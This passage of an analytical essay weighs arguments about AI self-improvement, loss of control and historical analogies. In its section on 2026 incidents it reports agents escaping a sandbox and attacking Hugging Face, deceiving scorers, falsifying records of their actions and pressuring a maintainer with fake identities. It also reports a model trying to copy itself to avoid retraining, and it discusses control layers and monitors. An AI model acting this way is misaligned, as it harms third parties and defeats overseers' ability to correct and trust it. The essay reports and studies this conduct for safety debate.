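The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, though their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they doubt that it will soon produce explosive economic growth. Such growth would require several further assumptions to hold at once, including that automated research makes technology in general advance explosively.

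Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how spending could account for part of what METR credits to AI. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes both human and AI researchers, and R&D compute is the computing power that runs their experiments. If AI doubles labour and compute stays the same, progress is about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). If compute doubles too, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy the computing power to test them. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

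This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can spend more on experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But it shows that the 80% figure depends on how one divides the credit between AI and spending. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could fairly attribute the resulting progress to either.

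The difference matters for forecasts because companies can copy an AI researcher almost for free, but they have to pay for every chip and wait for a factory to make it. If only labour increases, λ in the growth equation is 0.55, and an explosion requires β to be below 0.55. If R&D compute could keep pace with AI labour, the combined exponent would be 1, and an explosion would be much easier to sustain. Tadepalli concludes that governments could slow the acceleration by restricting R&D compute.

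A third explanation is that the jump may have come from training with large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than from coding agents or spending. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained this way. Coding agents were then too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models show no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from the same training method later.

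This would explain why each company's progress appears to follow one fairly straight line, then a steeper one. If AI were speeding up AI research, the line should keep getting steeper. The public data are too sparse to tell these patterns apart with confidence. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had access to internal data on the causes and mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. Both explanations could also be partly right, with a new training method responsible for much of the jump in 2025 and AI assistance for more of the pace a year later.

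Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubling of speed does not by itself show that λ exceeds β. A company that gives all its researchers a useful tool may speed up once and then stay at the faster pace. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the acceleration continues. Several measurements over the next year or two would be much more informative than a single before-and-after comparison.

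### AI on companies' real work

AECI measures performance on tests. Naam looks instead at the tasks that AI companies give to AI in their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates from January to July for AI on internal tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI published a longer and more detailed series in November.

From these data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for tasks that failed because staff had given unclear or impossible instructions, or because the AI's tools had broken. Estimates that start from METR's benchmark time horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long as his figure, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated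 the length of real tasks that AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If experts were a full ten times faster, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to about 3.3-fold. The rest may come from benchmark tasks being tidier than real research. AP reports that METR similarly warned that the acceleration in its study of Anthropic might be limited to well-specified tasks.

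A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, as the most recent estimate suggests, they grow 33-fold in about 18 months. If they double every seven months, this takes almost three years. So if the gap stays the same size, AI's performance on real work follows its benchmark performance with a delay of about one and a half to three years.

If the gap is widening, the delay grows. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week requires a little over seven doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, AI will reliably complete week-long research tasks in about two years and two months. If it doubles only once a year, that will take more than seven years. A shrinking gap would bring the date closer than either estimate. Whether the gap is widening or shrinking therefore matters more for the prospect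 of an explosion than its size today.

Naam's evidence that the gap is widening comes from June to October 2026, when OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This is the most important and least secure part of his case. Even on the fast trend, the horizon would double only about once in four months, so a change in the tasks staff delegated could hide the growth. People may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate. A full year of similar results would be much more convincing.

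Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. An AI that works reliably only on tasks of about 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time, because many long projects include short tasks. The researcher divides up the work, then checks and combines the results. If AI did half of all research work almost instantly and none of the rest, research would go twice as fast, which is about what METR found. AI can also attempt longer tasks when a person is ready to catch the failures. The comparison is loose, since METR studied Anthropic while Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not published equally detailed data on its own tasks.

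METR's study and Naam's figures support different predictions about what is likely to happen next. METR's study is good evidence that AI assistance has helped one leading company improve its models faster, which counts against the view that AI cannot contribute to its own development. It does not show that this faster progress will lead to still faster progress. Naam's figures are good evidence that AI still needs frequent human help with real research, but because they cover only one point in time, they cannot show how long that will last. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including most of the long, poorly defined tasks on which it now does worst.

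## The argument that capable AI would remain under control

If AI improves itself slowly, people will have more time to prepare for very capable systems, but they will still have to control them. The case that they might fail has four premises:

1. The system pursues goals. It picks actions for their results and tries another route when one fails.
2. Almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and to gain access, money or influence.
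3. Its developers can neither specify its goals completely nor check which goals training has given it.
4. It could defeat people's attempts to stop it.

If all four premises hold for a single system, people could lose control of it for good. To reject that conclusion, a sceptic has to show that at least one premise fails for each very powerful system anyone builds. Showing that most AI is harmless isn't enough, because a company that makes a program with no goal in the outside world, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, may also make one that pursues such a goal.

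### Where a drive for power would come from

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described intelligence as the ability to find new means to an end, and argued that the end has to come from elsewhere. Human goals came from natural selection, which favoured those who competed successfully for food, mates and status, but machines did not evolve this way. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). LeCun has also argued that designers choose an AI's objectives and can include limits on how it pursues them.

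They are right that intelligence does not imply ambition, but Dafoe and Russell warned about a badly specified objective, which can be dangerous without ambition. Dafoe and Russell also feared that people might be unable to undo the result.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how a system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, and Bostrom later developed the argument. One system might aim to cure a disease and another to win at chess, but both do better if nobody switches them off and if they have more computing power. Very different goals therefore share intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

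A toy model shows the logic. Suppose a system can either switch off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among n others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of these outcomes highest, the probability that it prefers to keep running is

n / (n + 1)

If a system can choose from nine outcomes besides switching off, staying on is better for 90% of goals. With 99 outcomes, the figure is 99%, so the more a system can do, the smaller the share of goals for which switching off is best.

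The model assumes that goals are random, whereas LeCun argues that designers choose them. They could, for example, reward a system for stopping whenever someone asks. A system also has little reason to seek power when its task is small. A program that proofreads a letter gains nothing from a second data centre, and trying to get one would delay the letter. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies best to long, difficult tasks with no natural stopping point. Even for those tasks, it would fail if designers could reliably give a system the objectives they chose.

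### Whether AI agents have goals

Language models once seemed to have removed the problem. They learn to predict text, which in practice means imitating people, so a model that imitates a kind assistant will mostly behave like one. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, recalls that *AI 2027* expected this to be temporary. Companies want agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, so developers add training that rewards success at tasks such as programming. On this account, the model acquires goals connected with success, such as finishing its current task and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general.

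A sceptic writing in Persuasion rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals". But Alexander argues that goals need not arise spontaneously, because the training that makes an agent useful also gives it goals.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, objects that even agents have no agenda. He describes an agent as a loop in which an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. The model produces plausible text, and a plausible plan may break rules that any junior engineer would take for granted. Newport compares running this loop unsupervised to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, which could predictably damage the neighbours' cars without planning to.

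The premise is about behaviour, so it can hold even if nothing inside the model resembles a wish, and he may well be right that nothing does. A loop that spends days trying new ways to reach the same result pursues a goal in the sense that matters for control, just as a chess program pursues checkmate.

Newport also points out that developers could build other kinds of AI. Tesla's self-driving software, the protein predictor AlphaFold, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, plan in other ways, and none has tried to gain extra powers. These examples are a good answer to the claim that all capable AI is dangerous, but each system does one kind of task, and companies want agents for open-ended work. One of Newport's readers replied that Alphabet owns AlphaFold's developer and Elon Musk owns both Tesla and an AI company, so Alphabet and Musk could easily have used the other methods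 if they worked better.

### Whether developers can specify and check goals

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail at small tasks first. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and nobody would trust a similar system with a factory. Pinker similarly objected in his book that it is odd to imagine a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but too stupid to understand an instruction.

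Both objections work well against the fear that a machine will misunderstand its orders, but less well against the fear that it will understand them and do something else. In a well-known example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle one area and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Its training had rewarded only points, so it was not confused about the purpose of racing. A much more capable system might know exactly what its developers wanted and behave well only while they were checking.

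Researchers call that possibility deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for deception. The writer in Persuasion adds that anyone can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it considers a request, though this helps only if the written reasoning matches the model's actual reasoning and somebody reads it.

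Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. More measurement would not resolve the uncertainty about nuclear war, because that risk depends largely on events that have not happened yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the risk from AI is more like the risk of nuclear war than the risk from the asteroid.

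Each comparison partly fits the problem. Experiments can show whether a particular kind of training produces hidden aims, but they can't show whether a company will decide to act on the result. A speculative risk can also deserve a lot of attention, as the asteroid YR4 did.

### Limiting what a system can do

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable AI systems from gaining too much power than depend on getting the systems' goals right. The usual fear, as they describe it, is that AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and that this power leads to loss of control. Alignment research responds by trying to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to decide how much power each system gets.

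They do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. Most of the methods they prefer come from existing engineering. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills could be allowed to read invoices but to pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed amount. A circuit breaker could freeze payments after an unusual number in an hour, auditors could check a sample each month, and staff could reverse mistakes. A simpler, more reliable AI could watch for suspicious requests. With these limits, the bill-paying system might do little damage even if it had very strange goals.

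Layers of protection can be powerful together. If each of five layers stops 90% of harmful actions, and their failures are independent, only one action in 100,000 gets past all five (0.1⁵). But an organisation that runs many agents needs even better odds. If they made 50,000 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 39%:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 0.39

The layers may not fail independently either. A capable agent can search for a combination of gaps, and a team in a hurry may switch off several layers at once.

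Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that defenders can use AI too. A company can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker finds them. This should help against misaligned AI as well as human criminals, provided the defenders' AI is trustworthy and there is time to make the repairs.

The deeper problem is that companies have commercial reasons to loosen their controls. The bill-paying AI would save more money if it could also choose suppliers, negotiate prices and sign contracts. If competitors allowed this, a cautious firm might feel it had to follow. Managers would hand over authority in steps that each looked sensible, so the AI would not have to seize it.

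Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI do larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation". They expect the errors of poorly controlled AI to discourage people from giving in to it, with help from regulation. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, the more cautious Waymo has done better than Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which lost its licence.

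Cars are a favourable example because a crash is obvious and investigators can usually trace it to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where harm is hard to attribute and market forces were arguably not enough. An AI agent that quietly collected access to computer systems might resemble social media more than cars until it used that access. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may face the greatest pressure to let machines act without waiting for a person.

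Nate Soares, who heads a non-profit concerned with AI risk, agrees with them that alignment is an engineering problem that people can solve, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*. He wants a global agreement to slow AI down because he thinks developers are running out of time. Steamboat regulators could learn from one explosion before the next, but that would be impossible with AI if the first serious loss of control were permanent.

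### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against outside systems or people without authorisation. These incidents offer some evidence on all four premises, although the agents were far from superintelligent and the tests encouraged hacking.

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined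 the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their method. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, but agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going. The extra work did not improve their scores.

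These conclusions about motive are well informed but not certain. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reported that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except what the report noted.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives more detail. The incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In one run, the model reasoned that its next step was a real attack and "not okay",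 then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so none had to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI concluded that the agent's deception was a by-product of trying to complete its task. Investigators could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

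Much of this supports the sceptics. People stopped the worst attempt in AISI's tests, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, though IST warns that companies with weaker defences might have suffered more. OpenAI had not applied its normal safeguards to the tests. It later found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

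The record gives less support to the expectation that people will use such controls when they have them. OpenAI had effective tools and some warning, but it failed to intervene in time. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests, but the agents found new weaknesses. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

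Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The Hugging Face attack is an imperfect test of this prediction, but its agents were both ineffective, since they gained nothing on their test, and dangerous, since they took control of parts of another company's computer systems.

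The agents' behaviour also gives some support to Omohundro and Bostrom. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Other agents read the same messages and declined to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Developers can evidently teach limits to some extent, as LeCun expects, but the limits did not hold reliably when the task was hard and other agents encouraged a break-in.

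### Security failure or early misalignment

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, described the breach as a model "doing exactly what it was told". Scott Alexander uses almost the same words in Astral Codex Ten to argue that the model was misaligned. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is only doing what it was told. Moussouris and Alexander largely agree about the events. She treats it as normal that a program will use any available means to complete its task and asks why the barriers failed, while he asks why the agents tried to get past them.

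In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He objects to descriptions of the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing, and would prefer an account written like an air-crash report. Such a report would make it easier to separate what the agents did from what people imagine they felt, but it would still have to explain why hundreds of programs attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions.

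Such incidents can also be seen as a normal consequence of complex technology. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program a student wrote to measure the size of the internet. The worm spread out of control and reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. This led to the creation of a national emergency response team, and the essay expresses hope for something similar now. The comparison is a useful guide to what governments should do, but it explains less about the cause, because a coding error made the worm spread too fast, while OpenAI's agents looked for new routes when staff closed the old ones.

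Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that OpenAI's way of testing had been normal for years and that the models had become more capable. IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had stopped when they met the same obstacle, so the weak barrier alone does not explain the breach. OpenAI's usual safeguards had a large effect, which suggests that the agents' tendencies alone don't explain it either. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, which seems right.

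People who call it early misalignment usually also mean that the same tendencies will become harder to control as AI improves. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Soares treats internet access as the first resource agents have taken, and thinks energy or computing power could be next. He concedes that "we're not there yet". IST rates the incidents 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It judges that the agents were focused on their immediate tasks rather than any broader goal.

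Later observations could separate the two views, if each makes a prediction in advance.

| What to observe | If weak security is the main problem | If misalignment grows with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with solvable tasks and clear limits | They almost always stay within the limits | Some still look for ways around them |
| More capable agents behind the same safeguards | Attempts to break out stay rare | Attempts become more frequent or harder to detect |
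| An order to shut down in the middle of a task | The agents comply | Some resist or try to copy themselves elsewhere |
| The end of the task | The agents stop | Some try to keep the access they have gained |

There is already a little evidence on the first row. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible without exceeding the task's limits. But in other runs, agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people, so this is only modest evidence against the security reading. Repeating the test with solvable tasks and explicit prohibitions would be much more informative.

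The only evidence on whether AI would resist shutdown comes from artificial tests. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes one in which testers led Claude Opus 4 to believe that a hostile group was about to retrain it, and it tried to copy the data that make up the model. Alexander asks whether OpenAI's agents would have resisted being switched off if that had meant losing their test score. Resistance outside a staged scenario would be strong evidence for instrumental convergence, and stronger still if the agents had no task left to finish.

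METR found that AI agents have already researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than escape their developers, but the same skill would serve either purpose.

This also makes the 100-fold improvement under OpenAI's normal safeguards harder to interpret. The agents may be following clear instructions, or they may behave better when they see signs that someone is watching. Developers could test this by secretly monitoring two groups of agents, one with reason to think it is being watched and one without. If both behaved equally well, ordinary controls would look much more dependable. If the difference grew as models became more capable, a successful audit would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave afterwards.

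## Comparisons with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and everyday machines

Much of the confidence that people will keep AI under control comes from the fact that civilisation has survived many technologies that earlier generations feared or mishandled. The sceptic writing in Persuasion lists cars, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have combined from different organisms) among the advances that needed rules, and expects sensible rules to work for AI too. People who warn of catastrophe often cite the same technologies.

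### What a comparison has to share

A reassuring argument from analogy has this form:

1. An earlier technology turned out to be manageable.
2. A particular feature made it manageable.
3. AI has that feature.
4. AI will therefore probably be manageable too.

The same form of argument supports the opposite conclusion if "dangerous" replaces "manageable". Both sides often leave out the second premise, although the argument depends on it. Cars became safer largely because crashes are frequent, visible and small enough for engineers and regulators to learn from. Cars and AI are also both commercial products that alarmed their early critics, but those similarities did not make cars safer. The comparison therefore gives some reason for optimism about AI failures that are frequent, visible and small enough to learn from, but hardly any about a failure from which society could not recover.

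Nuclear weapons need scarce uranium or plutonium, and training a leading AI model needs scarce chips. This similarity matters less because a thief can copy a stolen model but not stolen plutonium.

The table compares the technologies on features that could explain why one was manageable or dangerous. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Scarce inputs | Who can build it | Ease of detection | Warning from small accidents | Scope for defence | Acts on its own |
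|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Ten states so far, nine of which still have them | Fairly easy | Some, from false alarms | Weak, so states rely on deterrence | No |
| Nuclear power | Reactor fuel, large plants | States and large firms | Easy | Yes, but a first accident can be large | Good, through shutdown and containment | No |
| Engineered pathogens | Skill, equipment, made-to-order DNA | Skilled teams | Hard before release | Some, from laboratory leaks | Good but slow | Spreads by itself but makes no plans |
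| Cars and aircraft | None that limits them much | Many firms | Easy | Yes, often | Good | Only self-driving cars and autopilots, within one task |
| Year-2000 fault | None | Programmers created it by accident | Possible with a search of the code | Yes, in tests | Good, through repair | No |
| Advanced AI | Chips for training, far fewer for use | A few firms, but anyone can copy a published model | Easy for large data centres, hard for copies | Yes, but perhaps not for the worst failures | Uncertain | Yes, as an agent |

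No other row matches the one for AI, and the last column has no close precedent. But a particular use of AI may have a good match. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice is rather like a faulty car, while a freely available program for designing viruses is more like an engineered pathogen.

### Cars, aircraft and the year-2000 fault

Sceptics use cars and aircraft to argue that society can make a dangerous technology acceptable without banning it. Aviation is the stronger example because investigators study each serious crash and regulators can require every airline to make the same repair. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model until Boeing had changed it.

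An AI company could similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. In an interview published as RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that developers can no longer enforce safety controls on such a model after its release. Her team found that removing the built-in safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. How well the comparison with aircraft fits an AI model therefore depends on how a company releases the model as well as on how capable it is.

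People usually cite the year-2000 fault as a warning against panic. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted a general collapse of computer systems, which did not happen. An opinion piece in ITWeb, a technology publication, argues that such predictions made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control, and that dramatic stories about AI may do the same.

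The same piece acknowledges that the repairs took a lot of work, testing and coordination. The quiet New Year could therefore mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs succeeded. Programmers also had the unusual advantage of knowing the fault's cause and deadline, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. But nobody knows the date by which AI must be safe, and an AI agent may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

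### Chernobyl and the Asilomar meeting

Dafoe and Russell brought up nuclear power to answer Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions about AI ignore its benefits. They replied that an engineer who studies meltdowns is not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They added that Chernobyl suggests it may be unwise to claim that a powerful technology has no risks.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims there is no risk, but few sceptics do. Chernobyl is more useful as an example of how protection fails. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which its operators had disabled some safety systems. OpenAI's agents similarly broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran without its normal safeguards. But a damaged reactor stays where it is, and its fallout can spread but does not multiply or evade containment. Chernobyl is evidence that careful institutions can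 have terrible accidents, but it is much weaker evidence that such accidents could end civilisation.

Recombinant DNA is a more hopeful precedent. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that moving genes between organisms might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and they paused certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The feared disaster did not occur, and the technique became ordinary in medicine and research.

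The researchers at Asilomar had advantages that AI developers lack. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on public money, so funding bodies could insist on the rules. AI companies have investors, customers and rivals, so they would lose more by pausing voluntarily. Because the meeting dealt with accidents in legitimate research and left biological weapons off the agenda, it is a reasonable model for careful AI laboratories but a poor one for dealing with people who intend harm.

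### Rutherford and Szilard

Dafoe and Russell's other nuclear example concerns predictions that a technology will never arrive. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed hopes of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons break up atoms, releasing more neutrons that break up more atoms. Szilard had already had his idea when the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported Rutherford's speech in New Zealand on 13 September, under the words "A theory exploded".

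Rutherford's speech helped prompt Szilard's idea. Szilard had read a report of it in *The Times* earlier that day, according to the American Nuclear Society's article *Anniversary*. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, places the moment at a London traffic light on Tuesday 12 September. This was a day after Rutherford's dismissal, and the first working chain reaction followed nine years later, on 2 December 1942.

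By one account, Rutherford limited his claim to the means and knowledge available at the time. If so, his claim was correct in 1933, and the mistake was to treat the limits of existing methods as limits on future ones. The Stanford panel made a similar mistake in 2016 when it inferred that superhuman robots were probably impossible because the AI of the day was specialised.

A single case like this can refute the rule that a technology is safe to ignore if the leading expert dismisses it, but it cannot show how often leading experts are wrong. People retell the story because Rutherford was proved wrong so quickly, while correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual-motion machines, make less interesting stories. To estimate the error rate, a historian would need a list of dismissals compiled without regard to how they turned out. The list should also include predictions that were too optimistic,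 such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years.

The story also can't show how close superhuman AI is. Atomic energy was missing a mechanism that one person could think of on a walk. Superhuman AI might need one more idea or a dozen, and nobody can tell which from the history of physics.

A later episode supports a better argument for caution. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a companion piece to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about superhuman AI, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked his colleague Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi called them a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Even if 10% was a good estimate on the evidence Fermi had, it would still have justified preparing for a bomb.

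### What survival since 1945 proves

The most common nuclear comparison is that people have lived since 1945 with weapons that could destroy civilisation, so they can presumably live with AI. That record is weaker statistical evidence than it seems.

Suppose the probability of nuclear war is the same every year, p, and the years are independent. The probability of 81 years without one is

(1 − p)^81

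This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any yearly risk up to about 3.6%, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate. If the yearly risk had been higher, a peace this long would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next ten years |
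|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 31% |

A person who thought in 1945 that yearly risks of nuclear war of 0.1% and 1% were equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only about two to one, because 81 years is a small sample for a rare event.

The risk has also varied over time. It was surely higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than in a quiet year, and having avoided nuclear war so far, by luck or skill, does not guarantee avoiding it in future. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 kept on high alert on ballistic missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. In May, a conference to review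 the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

The argument from survival also has a selection problem, because only survivors can make it. At a yearly risk of 3.6%, only 5% of possible histories would have avoided nuclear war. If people survived every nuclear war, 5% of the histories that still had people in them would be free of nuclear war. If half of the wars killed everyone, the share would be about 10%. If all of them did, it would be 100%, and survivors would find no nuclear war in their past however dangerous the world had been.

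Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this survivorship bias. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The correction is probably modest for nuclear weapons, since most nuclear wars would leave many people alive. It matters more for technologies that might cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

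Even if survival showed that nuclear weapons were well managed, that success would be evidence about AI only if the reasons for it also applied to AI. One likely reason is that fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, is scarce. This scarcity limits how many weapons a state can make, and inspectors can count the material. SIPRI estimates, for example, that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Advanced chips could serve a similar purpose for AI, because training a leading model takes a large data centre that is hard to hide. A treaty could limit training by restricting chips, but it would be much less able to control copies of a finished model.

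Deterrence is another likely reason. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, yet both countries took steps to avoid escalation. Each had a government, a territory and a population to lose. Deterrence could also restrain a state from using AI in an attack that its enemies could trace. It is less promising against an anonymous group, and it does not obviously apply to an AI acting on its own aims, which, unlike a warhead, would not need a person to decide to launch it.

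### The same tools for viruses and vaccines

Engineered pathogens are in some ways a closer match for AI. A pathogen can copy itself, small teams can work on one without a factory, and the knowledge involved has many good uses. The writer in Persuasion accepts that AI could help design deadly viruses, but asks whether a ban would also stop people from using the same AI to develop vaccines.

Cara (2026) reports in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* that a vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge has already passed a phase I trial. It appeared safe in healthy volunteers and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. Phase I trials are small and do not establish whether a vaccine prevents disease, so years of work may remain.

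AI has also designed complete viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute made nearly 300 AI-designed genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses, according to *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026). These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope to use them against infections. A virus that could cause a human pandemic would also have to spread between people and evade their immune systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the research, found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory.

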